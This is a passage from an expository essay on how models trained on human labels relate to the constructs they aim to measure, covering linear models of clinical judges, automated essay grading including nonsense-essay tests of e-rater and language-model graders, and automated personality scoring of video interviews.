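Wiggins and Kohen (1971) found a much larger gain. They asked psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois to forecast other graduate students' first-year grades from ten measures, including aptitude tests, college grades, and peer ratings. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists 98 judges and 110 profiles for this study, while *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives 80 judges and 90 students. The judges' forecasts had an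 average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.50 for models of their judgments, and every model beat its judge. A repetition with 41 judges at the University of Oregon gave averages of 0.37 and 0.43.

Models of judges usually do better than the judges themselves. Across 259 task settings, Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean accuracy of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their models. The advantage was larger when the judges were less consistent and the outcome was more predictable. Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded studies in which judges received feedback and found that models did better in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain was 0.07 overall, 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices.

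Dawes knew of one published exception, a 1976 study by Libby in which 43 loan officers judged from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and their models about 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, which had very skewed distributions, and reanalysed the data. This time, 72% of the models beat their loan officers. Whether a model beats the person it is based on can thus depend on how the analyst prepares the cues.

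### Random weights

In 1971, Dawes explained these results much as Goldberg did, arguing that the judge follows valid principles poorly and the model extracts those principles. Dawes withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." He now suspected that any sensible linear model would beat the judges, wherever its weights came from.

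To check, Dawes put the cues on a common scale and reversed them where necessary, so that a higher value always predicted a higher outcome. He and a colleague then built 10,000 models for each data set, each with a random positive weight for every cue, and compared their average accuracy with that of the judges and the models of the judges. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the correlations with the outcome that Dawes reported in 1979. The last column is for regressions fitted to the outcomes of some cases and tested on others.

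| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
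| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights matched or beat the judges in all five studies, and beat the models of the judges in three. Equal weights beat both the judges and their models in all five studies. In three studies, equal weights also beat regression weights fitted to the outcomes, which Dawes attributed to having too few cases to estimate the regression weights well.

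Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to be similar. If two cues are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first twice and the second once correlates 0.80 with a score that counts the first once and the second twice. If the cues correlate 0.5 with each other, the two scores correlate 0.93. Reversing the sign of a weight lowers the correlation far more than changing its size.

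Beating the judge is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the judge's expertise. A better test is to compare it with a model that uses the same cues, with weights of the right sign, but was not trained on labels. In Goldberg's data, the fitted models had an average accuracy of 0.31 and models with random weights 0.30, which means they correlated with the best linear rule at about 0.68 and 0.65. On average, the models had learned almost nothing useful from the psychologists' ratings about how much weight each scale deserved. But individual models ranged from 0.16 to 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.46. Some of the ratings did contain good weights, but identifying which ones required the diagnoses.

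In the study of faculty ratings, training on the judges' labels seems to have made predictions worse. The judges, members of Oregon's admissions committee, had rated applicants from their test scores, college grades and the quality of their college. A model of these ratings predicted the faculty's later opinion of the students less well than random weights did. This evidence is weak, because the comparison with the committee's ratings covered only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted.

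Random weights also depend on human knowledge, because somebody chose the cues and decided whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes thought that experts are good at this but bad at combining the cues, and cited a study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, models of the doctors' overall ratings predicted survival no better than the ratings themselves. Such models remove inconsistency from the ratings, but that doesn't improve predictions if the underlying rule has no validity.

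This limits how far Dawes's result applies to modern machine learning. A model that receives raw pixels or text has no list of cues with known signs, so it must learn them in training, and random weights would be useless. But when such a model outperforms its supervisors, as some language models do, one can still ask how much of its ability came from their labels.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, separated the effect of consistency from that of good weighting in data on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated the candidates on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then combined these into an overall rating. In three samples, the overall ratings correlated 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. Random positive weights, with the same set applied to every candidate, gave average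 correlations of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. They beat the experts in 77% of the simulations for the first sample and in all of them for the other two. When Yu and Kuncel drew new random weights for each candidate, the averages fell to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12. In the second and third samples, the experts' overall ratings were about as accurate as weights that changed at random from one candidate to the next. The experts may have had information beyond the seven ratings, but they still predicted the supervisors' ratings less accurately than consistent random weights did on average. The supervisors' ratings were themselves a proxy for job performance.

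### The diagnosis was also a label

The "actual" diagnoses in Goldberg's study were also judgments. Ganzach explains that the clinics' staff based them mainly on information about the patients' past and present behaviour, and to some extent on psychological tests. Random errors in the diagnoses would not change whether the psychologists or the models did better, but errors related to the MMPI scores might.

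Such errors are likely, because staff had the MMPI results for 469 of the 861 patients when they diagnosed them, a problem known as criterion contamination. If the staff read the profiles much as Meehl's psychologists did, a model of the psychologists would match the diagnoses even where both were wrong about the patient. The regression fitted to the diagnoses, which had a correlation of 0.46, could have learned the same way of reading the profiles.

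This effect can be checked for in Goldberg's results for the separate samples. In the three samples where staff had seen the MMPI, the average correlation with the diagnoses, weighted by number of patients, was 0.31 for the psychologists and 0.36 for their models. In the three where staff had not seen it, the averages were 0.18 and 0.16. The models' advantage thus disappears in the 300 cases with independent diagnoses, but only because of one sample of 181 patients, in which the psychologists were ahead by 0.07. The models did better in the two smaller samples. The clinics also differed in other ways, so contamination may not explain the difference. But the correlations with the independent diagnoses are the better guide to how well the psychologists and their models recognised psychosis from the test, and both are low, even though Meehl's data included only patients with a clear diagnosis.

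## Essay grades as labels for writing quality

In automatic essay grading, the construct is writing quality and the label is a human grade. Developers usually train and test their programs on human grades because no later event shows how good an essay was. By contrast, a later event such as a bankruptcy or a patient's death can show that a forecast was wrong.

### Page's trins and proxes

Ellis Page, a former English teacher, began Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page (1967) used *trin* for a quality that matters in itself to a human judge, such as apt word choice, and *prox* for anything the computer could measure to approximate a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Proxes are cues, and trins make up the construct. But in Page's account of the first trial,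 the teachers' judgments of overall quality "formed the trins", so the trial was already treating the label as the construct.

At least four teachers independently graded each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program measured 30 proxes, and a linear regression found the weights that best predicted the grades. Variation in word length (0.53) and average word length (0.51) had the strongest correlations with the grades. The correlations were −0.48 for the use of words from a list of common ones, 0.34 for the number of commas, 0.32 for essay length and −0.21 for spelling errors. Essay length received the largest weight in the regression. The weighted sum of all 30 proxes correlated 0.71 with the grades, even though the program largely ignored word order and most of its counts would have stayed the same if the words within each sentence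 had been shuffled.

Page then fitted the weights to 138 essays and used them to grade 138 essays by other students. The program's grades had correlations of 0.48 to 0.53 with those of four teachers, whose grades had correlations of 0.44 to 0.61 with one another. Page published the correlations under the title "Which One is the Computer?" without saying which of the five sets of grades came from the program.

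In 1966 Page had 32 English teachers grade 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers for each essay, to test critics' expectation that a computer would fail at judging creativity. The same 30 proxes predicted creativity about as well as mechanics, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.64. Spearman's correction for unreliability raised these correlations to 0.78 and 0.69, and the increase was larger for creativity because the teachers agreed less about it. Page concluded that any difficulty with creativity came from the human grades. A halo effect could also explain why the proxes predicted both traits about equally well. Page's 2003 chapter on Project Essay Grade reports that grades for different traits tend to correlate highly and that many judges rate all the traits much the same.

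### Agreement as the standard of success

According to Page's chapter, human judges must define an essay's true quality, and the average grade comes closer to it as the number of judges grows. By this definition, an error that all judges share does not count as an error, and a program has the advantage of avoiding individual judges' inconsistency.

In the 1990s the Educational Testing Service (ETS) tested PEG on essays from a licensing examination for teachers. Page's team fitted the program to 1,014 essays and used it to predict the grades that six judges had given another 300. The predictions correlated with individual judges' grades at 0.72 to 0.78, while the judges' grades correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.75. Viadero (1995), in *Making the Grade*, reported a correlation of 0.88 with the six judges' average. Page imagined passing essays under seven doors, with human judges behind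 six and the computer behind the seventh, where an observer could identify the computer because its grades agreed best with the others.

Some critics objected that proxes were the wrong things to measure. Page replied that testing programmes judge human graders by the same standard, since they don't invite back those who correlate poorly with their colleagues. Page granted that the grader they drop might be the one who is "really qualified", but nobody would ever know. The standard was also practical because large programmes typically paid two people to grade each essay, and a computer program that agreed with the first grader as well as the second did could save one salary. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a competition for automatic graders, which drew about 150 teams according to Lamoreaux's *Robo-Grader*. The prize went to the program that came closest to the human scores.

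Requiring a program to agree with a human grader as well as a second human does can favour the wrong program if graders share a bias. Suppose a third of the variance in each grader's scores comes from quality, a third from length, which both graders reward regardless of quality, and a third from chance. The two graders' scores then correlate 0.67. A program that gives equal weight to quality and length correlates 0.82 with each grader, so it passes, but it correlates only 0.71 with quality. A program that measured quality perfectly would fail because it would correlate only 0.58 with each grader.

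In many examinations, a program that considers only essay length can agree with human graders almost as well as human graders agree with one another. Attali and Burstein (2006) noted this common finding in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, which describes ETS's own grading program, and wrote, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." Chung and Baker, in the same 2003 book as Page's chapter, likewise called agreement a necessary but insufficient condition for validity. They wanted evidence that scores rise when teaching improves students' writing, and that irrelevant skills such as typing do not unduly affect the scores.

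People who write well under time pressure also tend to write more, so rewarding length is not necessarily a bias. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman compared data from several tests and found that the relationship between length and score weakened as the time allowed increased. Length accounted for 40–60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. The tests also differed in other ways, so time may not explain the whole decline. But a program trained on grades for 25-minute essays would probably give length too much weight when grading a term paper.

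E-rater had features named after writing qualities, but several of them reflected essay length. "Organization" depended on the number of discourse elements, such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, and "development" on their average length in words. Perelman cites a finding by two ETS researchers that the total number of words could replace both features.

### Nonsense essays and the testing companies' replies

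A tester can find out whether a program measures quality or cues by writing an essay that has the cues without the quality. A student in one of PEG's early classroom trials did this by arguing that an outdoor recreation club would be too dangerous because of rabid aardvarks and sharks in the swimming pools. The student told Viadero that the essay received a high score.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator for a more systematic test. It takes up to three keywords and produces a meaningless but grammatical-looking essay full of long, rare words. Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that they submitted 38 such essays to an ETS practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools. All received at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received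 a 6. One of the top-scoring essays contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, near the site's 1,000-word limit. Perelman had reached this length by interleaving paragraphs from two generated essays.

ETS researchers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 essays with BABEL, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with a new measure of coherence gave somewhat lower scores on three of the five tasks, but the scores were still much too high. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise BABEL essays, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. It also flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 real examination essays. Human graders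 had given nearly all of the flagged essays the lowest score or no score.

The detector identifies BABEL essays without enabling e-rater to assess meaning. It uses e-rater's own features, and the BABEL essays did not overlap with real ones on vocabulary sophistication, so that feature alone was enough to identify them. Cahill and colleagues also tested the average relatedness of the words in an essay, which measures incoherence more directly. It separated nonsense from real essays well on four tasks but much less well on the fifth, where students had to summarise two sources.

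Perelman answered that no student could use the generator in an examination, and that the real danger was coaching, because students can learn to pad their essays and memorise rare words, which the detector would almost certainly miss. ETS had some evidence on milder tricks. In a 2014 study that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80–90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objected that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. In an earlier ETS study, writing experts and others who tried to trick e-rater found it easier to get an undeserved high score than an undeserved low one, and repeating paragraphs was enough to get a high one. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) note in *Stumping e-rater* that ETS responded by adding flags to later versions.

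The companies also reply that people read the essays too. On the GRE, if e-rater's score is far from the human grader's, another expert reads the essay and ETS typically discards the machine score. Page recommended in 1995 that at least one person look at every essay. But Utah later used PEG as the only grader of its state writing test, according to Lamoreaux. Australia planned to introduce machine scoring in NAPLAN, its national school tests, by 2020. Perelman discussed objections in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017), and the authorities then postponed the plan indefinitely.

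### Groups that humans and machines grade differently

Automated and human scores can agree closely overall but differ for particular groups. Perelman cites ETS research from 2012 in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did, and scored essays by African Americans lower than the humans did. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) examined these gaps for ETS in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth's summary, e-rater seemed less severe than humans on language errors, overvalued organization and development, and sometimes undervalued content.

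ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools in China teach students to memorise long passages. A human grader may recognise such a passage as somewhat off topic, while e-rater scores it as fluent, well-organised prose. Perelman suggested that the types of error also matter. E-rater's classroom version found only about 40% of errors with articles such as "a" and "the", but was good at spotting non-standard verb forms, which are more common in African American English.

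These gaps show that human and machine grades depend on different cues. Researchers need another measure of writing to tell which grades are closer to the students' writing ability. Perelman cites a study in which scores from the classroom version predicted course grades accurately for every group except African Americans. This is a reason to distrust the machine's scores for that group, though course grades are also teachers' judgments.

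### Graders built on large language models

A grader built on a large language model receives the whole text, including word order, and needs no list of proxes. Developers can fine-tune the model on human-graded essays, or give it only the scoring rubric and ask for a grade. Fine-tuning uses the same training target as Page's system, human grades, so even a more capable model will learn to reward length if the graders do.

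Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested the second approach on 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two sets of scores) / (mean squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Testing programmes commonly require 0.70. The best of 18 open-weight models reached 0.60, and the median was 0.48. On a subset of 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 0.73, about the same as the agreement between human graders. The margin of error is wide because the subset is so small.

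The open-weight models' scores bunched in the middle of the scale and correlated much less with essay length than human scores did. The rank correlation with length was 0.73 for human scores and 0.42 for the typical model. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point higher than the human graders did, and the longest fifth about three quarters of a point lower.

Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-graded essays to convert different scores to the human scale, and tested the results on the other 900. The table also gives figures they cite for human graders and for models trained on human grades.

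| Grader | Agreement with human scores (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, rubric only | 0.58 |
| Average of the three best models, rescaled | 0.62 |
| Essay length alone, rescaled | 0.69 |
| Three best models plus length, rescaled | 0.76 |
| A second human grader | 0.75 |
| Models trained on human grades | 0.78–0.80 |

A word count agreed with the human graders better than the open-weight models did, even after rescaling, so by Page's standard it would be the better grader. But the models' scores still correlated with the human scores among essays of similar length, so they reflected something else that the graders valued. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models that give length less weight may be closer to the quality the rubric describes. It is also possible that the longer essays developed their arguments better and the models scored them too low. Comparing scores with human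 grades cannot show which explanation is right, because the grades themselves may give length too much weight.

Experiments that change one feature of a text offer more direct evidence. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a language-model grader on written answers about how to handle workplace-style situations, where prose style is usually irrelevant. Meaningless padding made little difference to the scores. Duplicating text generally lowered them, although it had raised scores from older programs. The sophistication of the writing also had fairly little effect, whereas in earlier studies spelling errors had greatly affected human graders' scores.

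Other language-model graders do react to style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two older open models marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing, but barely did so for mathematics answers. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that models often graded grammar and conventions more harshly than people did, whereas e-rater was lenient on language errors. The harsher grammar scores may only reflect a difference in scale, since they are meant to measure grammar, but a penalty for informal wording is harder to defend in a score for the quality of an argument.

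Models that understand text better can use cues that older programs could not detect, such as whether a passage is padding. This has not changed what a model learns from human grades. A model that receives only a rubric may avoid the graders' preference for length, but developers can easily reintroduce it by adjusting the scores to match human ones. In one example from Rangel and Davalos, three models each gave a 610-word essay a 3, the adjustment for length raised the score to 4, and the human score was 5. The adjustment improved agreement with human scores, but it depended on the assignment. When the researchers fitted it to six assignments and applied it to a seventh, which had the longest essays, agreement fell below that of the best unadjusted model. They advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions.

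## Personality scores from video interviews

Personality models commonly learn from one of two kinds of label, self-reports or ratings by other people, whereas automatic essay graders mostly learn from one kind. Self-reports and others' ratings often disagree, so researchers can train the same kind of model on the same recordings with each label in turn and compare the results.

*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) examined personality scores from automated video interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions and software scores the recordings. One vendor had conducted more than a million of these interviews by mid-2019, but there was little published evidence about what such scores measured. The study covered the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.

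### One set of recordings, two labels

The models learned from mock interviews with 1,073 people in three samples. In the first, 324 workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk talked about topics such as a personal story, their dream job or a setback. In the second, 432 students described themselves, a time they had shown leadership and a time they had worked well in a team. In the third, 317 students answered five questions, each written to bring out one of the five traits.

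For the self-report label, interviewees filled in a personality questionnaire of 50 or 60 items. For the other label, three or more raters with one to two hours of training watched each recording and rated the interviewee on a ten-item scale. The raters were doctoral students for the first sample and undergraduate assistants for the other two. Hickman and colleagues call them interviewers, although the raters only watched the videos.

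Software turned each interview into a long list of cues. The verbal cues included the number of words, the share of long words, and counts of particular words and phrases. The vocal cues included pitch, loudness and speech rate, and the facial cues covered head position and 19 kinds of facial movement. Hickman and colleagues fitted elastic-net regressions, which are linear models that shrink the weights of all cues and drop many of them. They fitted one model for each combination of two labels, five traits and three samples, for a total of 30.

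On held-out interviews from the same sample, models trained on self-reports had an average correlation of 0.12 with the self-reports, and models trained on interviewers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.40 with those ratings. For conscientiousness, the self-report models' correlation was 0.01. The table gives averages for each trait. Its last two columns come from a fourth sample of 99 students, who answered the same questions twice, about 16 days apart on average.

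| Trait | Self-reports with interviewers' ratings | Interviewer models with held-out ratings | Same model, two interviews | Models from different samples, two interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Emotional stability | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

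Self-reports and interviewer ratings matched least closely on conscientiousness, yet models trained on the interviewer ratings predicted it better than any other trait except extraversion. These models learned something about conscientiousness that interviewers agreed on but that had little to do with how people described themselves.

Random label error probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.12 and 0.40. The self-report questionnaires had reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.93, based on agreement between items, while the interviewers' average ratings had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.89, based on agreement between raters. These are different kinds of reliability, but on these figures the self-reports were less noisy and should have been easier to predict.

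The amount of data may explain part of the gap. Each sample had usable self-reports from only 170 to 382 people. Hickman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Park and others in which models trained on the Facebook posts and self-reports of nearly 70,000 people reached an average correlation of 0.38. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes InterviewBERT, a model for job interview answers, whose predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with applicants' self-rated traits. So models can learn to predict self-reports from language, although applicants who want to impress may flatter themselves in both the interview and the questionnaire, which would raise the correlation.

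### Repeat interviews and new questions

When the 99 students repeated the interview, both kinds of model gave moderately stable scores. The average correlation between the two interviews was 0.46 for the self-report models and 0.50 for the interviewer models. Personality questionnaire scores were more stable in one study, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 over six years.

Scores from the models trained on self-reports of emotional stability had a retest correlation of 0.76, one of the highest in the study. But when Hickman and colleagues applied these models to interviews from other samples, the scores correlated at only about 0.10 with self-reported emotional stability. The scores reflected something about people that stays the same from one interview to the next but is mostly not the trait the questionnaire measures.

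A stricter check takes two models trained on different samples to predict the same trait, and compares one model's score for the first interview with the other's score for the second. If both models measure the trait, their scores should agree. The interviewer models passed this check for extraversion and, less clearly, for conscientiousness. They failed it for emotional stability, with a correlation of 0.05. The self-report models failed it for nearly every trait.

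Some vendors let clients write their own interview questions, so Hickman and colleagues also tested each model on the other samples, where people had answered different questions. The self-report models' average correlation with their label fell to 0.07. The interviewer models' average fell only from 0.40 to 0.37, and for one model of conscientiousness the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.52. A later dissertation, *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, likewise found that personality scores based on answers about vocational interests had about as sound a structure as scores based on answers to questions written for personality. These results could mean that personality shows in whatever people talk about, or that the scores depend mainly on a general way of speaking that changes little with the question.

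The evidence for the interviewer models' discriminant validity was mixed. Their scores correlated on average 0.40 with ratings of the same trait and about 0.20 with ratings of other traits. But scores for different traits from the same source, whether model or interviewers, correlated about 0.31 on average. For the models trained on the third sample, scores for two different traits were as closely related as a score and its own label. Human interviewers did worse in an earlier study, where ratings of different traits agreed more closely than ratings of the same trait from different sources.

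### Talkativeness, long words and school grades

Many of the cues that the interviewer models used look sensible. In all three samples, people scored higher on extraversion if they spoke more, louder and faster, and if their smiling varied more. They scored higher on agreeableness if they talked about helping. The word stem "creativ" had a large weight in two of the three openness models. Words for anxiety and other negative emotions lowered the score in two of the three emotional stability models.

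Hickman and colleagues count the fit between cues and traits as evidence of validity, but one would expect the same fit from a model that had learned people's beliefs about the traits. Interviewers share those beliefs, and would presumably rate a loud, smiling talker as extraverted whether or not the person is.

The cues for conscientiousness are less clearly valid. In all three models, more words and more long words raised the score, while words of assent such as "OK" and "yes" lowered it. A long, careful answer might come from a diligent person or from one who is merely articulate.

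Grades and test scores can be used to check the personality scores, since they came from neither the interviewers nor the models. Earlier research found that conscientiousness is strongly related to grades in high school and college, and that openness is related to verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. The next table averages the correlations that Hickman and colleagues report for the two main student samples. The models that produced the scores were trained on other samples. The ACT is another US college admission test.

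| Who or what scored conscientiousness | High school grades | College grades | SAT verbal | SAT maths | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The students themselves | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Interviewers | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Models of interviewers | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.17 |

The students' self-reports correlate more strongly with grades than with most test scores, as expected. The interviewers' ratings correlate with test scores at least as strongly as with grades, which suggests that interviewers partly mistook verbal ability for conscientiousness. The models' scores also correlate with the verbal test and the ACT, but hardly at all with college grades, which the interviewers' ratings did predict to some extent. For this trait, the models may have learned the interviewers' response to fluent speech and missed some of what the interviewers judged correctly.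 The evidence is tentative because some of these correlations come from about 160 students and differences of 0.1 could be due to chance.

The results for agreeableness are more favourable to the models. Students with higher agreeableness scores did worse on SAT maths, with average correlations of about −0.2 whether the scores came from the students, the interviewers or the models. This agreement would be expected if all three measured the same trait, but a background difference such as gender, which a voice often reveals, could also produce it.

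In the larger student sample, Hickman and colleagues found that the models' scores explained 2–3% of the variance in high school grades and 6–7% in SAT maths beyond what the two sets of human reports explained. As with the models of psychologists' diagnoses, some of this gain may come from removing the judges' inconsistency. The scores contain information about students, but this result doesn't show that the information is about personality.

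### Better judges or the same evidence

One possible explanation for why the interviewers' ratings were so much easier to predict is that interviewers recognise some traits better than people recognise their own. Hickman and colleagues cite a theory that observers are good judges of visible traits such as extraversion, while people know more about their own inner states. Self-serving bias may also distort self-reports of traits that people value, such as conscientiousness. If so, a model trained on interviewers' ratings learns from the better label. One result fits this theory. The interviewer models predicted interviewers' ratings significantly better than the self-report models predicted self-reports for every trait except emotional stability, which is the least visible.

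The other explanation is that the interviewers and the models had the same evidence, a few minutes of video. Anything that influenced a rating, whether it was a sign of the trait or prompted a stereotype, was also available to the models. People who fill in a questionnaire can draw on years of experience that the recording does not contain. A model should therefore predict interviewers' ratings better than self-reports even if interviewers are poor judges of personality.

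The correlation between the two labels limits how well both can measure the trait. If self-reports and interviewers' ratings have nothing in common except the trait, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with the trait. For conscientiousness, that correlation is 0.09. Self-reports might correlate 0.75 with the trait and interviewers' ratings 0.12, or the reverse, or both might correlate 0.30. At least one of the labels must correlate 0.30 or less with the trait, but the data can't show which. If the labels also share a bias, the product would be smaller than 0.09.

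A third measure with errors independent of the other two would show how well the interviewers measure the trait, for the same reason that Egami and Shin's method needs three labels. If the three measures share only the trait, the square of the interviewers' correlation with the trait equals the product of their correlations with the other two measures, divided by the correlation between those two.

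The calculation also assumes that there is a single trait to measure. Some psychologists hold that self-reports describe a person's identity and observers' reports describe their reputation. On that view, the interviewer models measure something real, the reputation a person acquires in a short interview. An employer who wants to know how someone will behave at work would need to show that this reputation is related to that behavior.

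Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewer models may work across samples because raters share stereotypes about appearance and common ways of interpreting behaviour. They add that such habits are not always errors. A halo effect, for example, may arise partly because desirable qualities tend to occur together. Other psychologists use similar methods explicitly to model the judge. In *Towards a better understanding of social judgments using machine learning*, Grunenberg, Klinz and colleagues extracted cues from people's language to study how others judge their performance. The same fitted model could also be sold as a test of the speaker.

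In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Minnesota, *Choosing a “Source of Truth”*, Auer (2022) examined the choice of label directly. Auer trained language-based models on interview transcripts and found, as Hickman and colleagues had, that they predicted interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness much better than they predicted self-reports. Auer also compared the psychometric properties of the models' scores, such as validity, with those of the labels, and found that each kind of model produced scores resembling the ratings it was trained on. Auer called this a "proxy effect".

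The resemblance was not exact, and Auer warned against assuming that a model's scores have the properties of its training labels. The two should differ somewhat, because a model averages out random error and because it scores every trait from the same transcript, which can make different traits look more alike. A vendor that has validated its human ratings therefore still has to validate the model.

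### Real applicants and job performance

Hickman and colleagues had no measure of job performance, which employers care about. SIOP lists this in its summary of the study as one reason for employers to proceed cautiously. Two later studies used job performance as an outcome.

Stevenor and colleagues trained models on interviewers' ratings of low-stakes interviews and applied them to 107 people in high-stakes ones. The models' scores were closer to the interviewers' ratings than to the applicants' self-reports or ratings from their references. The scores were also related to the applicants' interview behaviour, biographical information and hireability in similar ways to the interviewers' ratings. These results suggest that the models reproduce interviewers' impressions. Scores for every trait except emotional stability also correlated strongly with the number of words the applicant spoke,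 even though the models used a modern language model to represent what people said.

Supervisors later rated the job performance of 25 people. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with the models' scores, but none of the correlations were statistically significant. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so this result is little evidence on whether the scores predict job performance.

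The larger study, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, comes from HireVue, a company that sells interview scoring and employed four of the researchers. They built models for 15 competencies, such as adaptability, composure and problem solving, using interviews with real applicants. The models received only the applicants' words, without vocal or facial cues. Thirty trained evaluators supplied the labels, using scales that describe what a weak, middling or strong answer contains. At least two evaluators rated each answer, and the averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.66.

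The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with these ratings, well above the 0.40 in Hickman and colleagues' study. Liff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the scales, which evaluators used to rate what the applicant said in one answer instead of judging personality broadly. This makes the label easier to learn because it is closer to the text. Scores were also more stable, with an average retest correlation of 0.72 among applicants who interviewed twice.

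The competencies were harder to tell apart, with an average correlation of 0.58 between their scores. Communication scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the other competencies, higher than their correlation with the evaluators' own ratings of communication. The method may have contributed to this overlap. Evaluators rated communication at the same time as whichever competency the question was about. The company then tuned a language model to predict the communication ratings and used its representation of the text as cues in all 15 models.

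In five organisations, with 1,124 people in total, the average of an applicant's or employee's competency scores correlated at 0.24 with job performance. Performance measures included customer satisfaction with call-centre staff and supervisors' ratings of maintenance workers. This is the best evidence for interview scores, because the outcome came from people who had no part in labelling the interviews. The correlation is lower than the 0.32 that a meta-analysis found for structured interviews with human raters. Nobody rated the interviews in these five organisations, so it's unclear whether people would have predicted performance better than the models did.

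A correlation of 0.24 means the scores account for about 6% of the variance in measured performance. That can be useful to a company with thousands of applicants. But Liff and colleagues averaged the competency scores before comparing them with performance, so the result supports the overall score, not the claims that individual scores measure traits such as composure or dependability. A general ability to give good answers could produce the same correlation.

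*Are automated video interviews smart enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025) examines cognitive ability. This is a more promising construct than personality for testing models that score video interviews, because a cognitive test has right and wrong answers and can serve as a reference measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

### Language models as raters

Large language models can score interviews without any rated examples, as they can with essays. This avoids copying a particular group of interviewers, but the scores may still disagree with other measures. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared language models' scores for 555 real interviews with the speakers' answers to a short personality questionnaire. The models' scores were internally consistent but agreed poorly with the questionnaire.

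Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, found a similar weakness in a different task, in which 374 people talked about characters in a picture. When a language model scored the answers directly, its ranking of people partly matched the ranking from their self-reported traits, especially for extraversion, but its errors were larger than if it had given everyone the average score. A method that first extracted cues and then learned from self-reports how to weight them had an average correlation of 0.26. Training on self-reports may account for some of the improvement.

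*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine models rate answers to interview questions on a five-point scale, producing 4,600 ratings. The ratings were so concentrated on a few values that the scale effectively had only about two categories, and repeated ratings of the same answer were unreliable.

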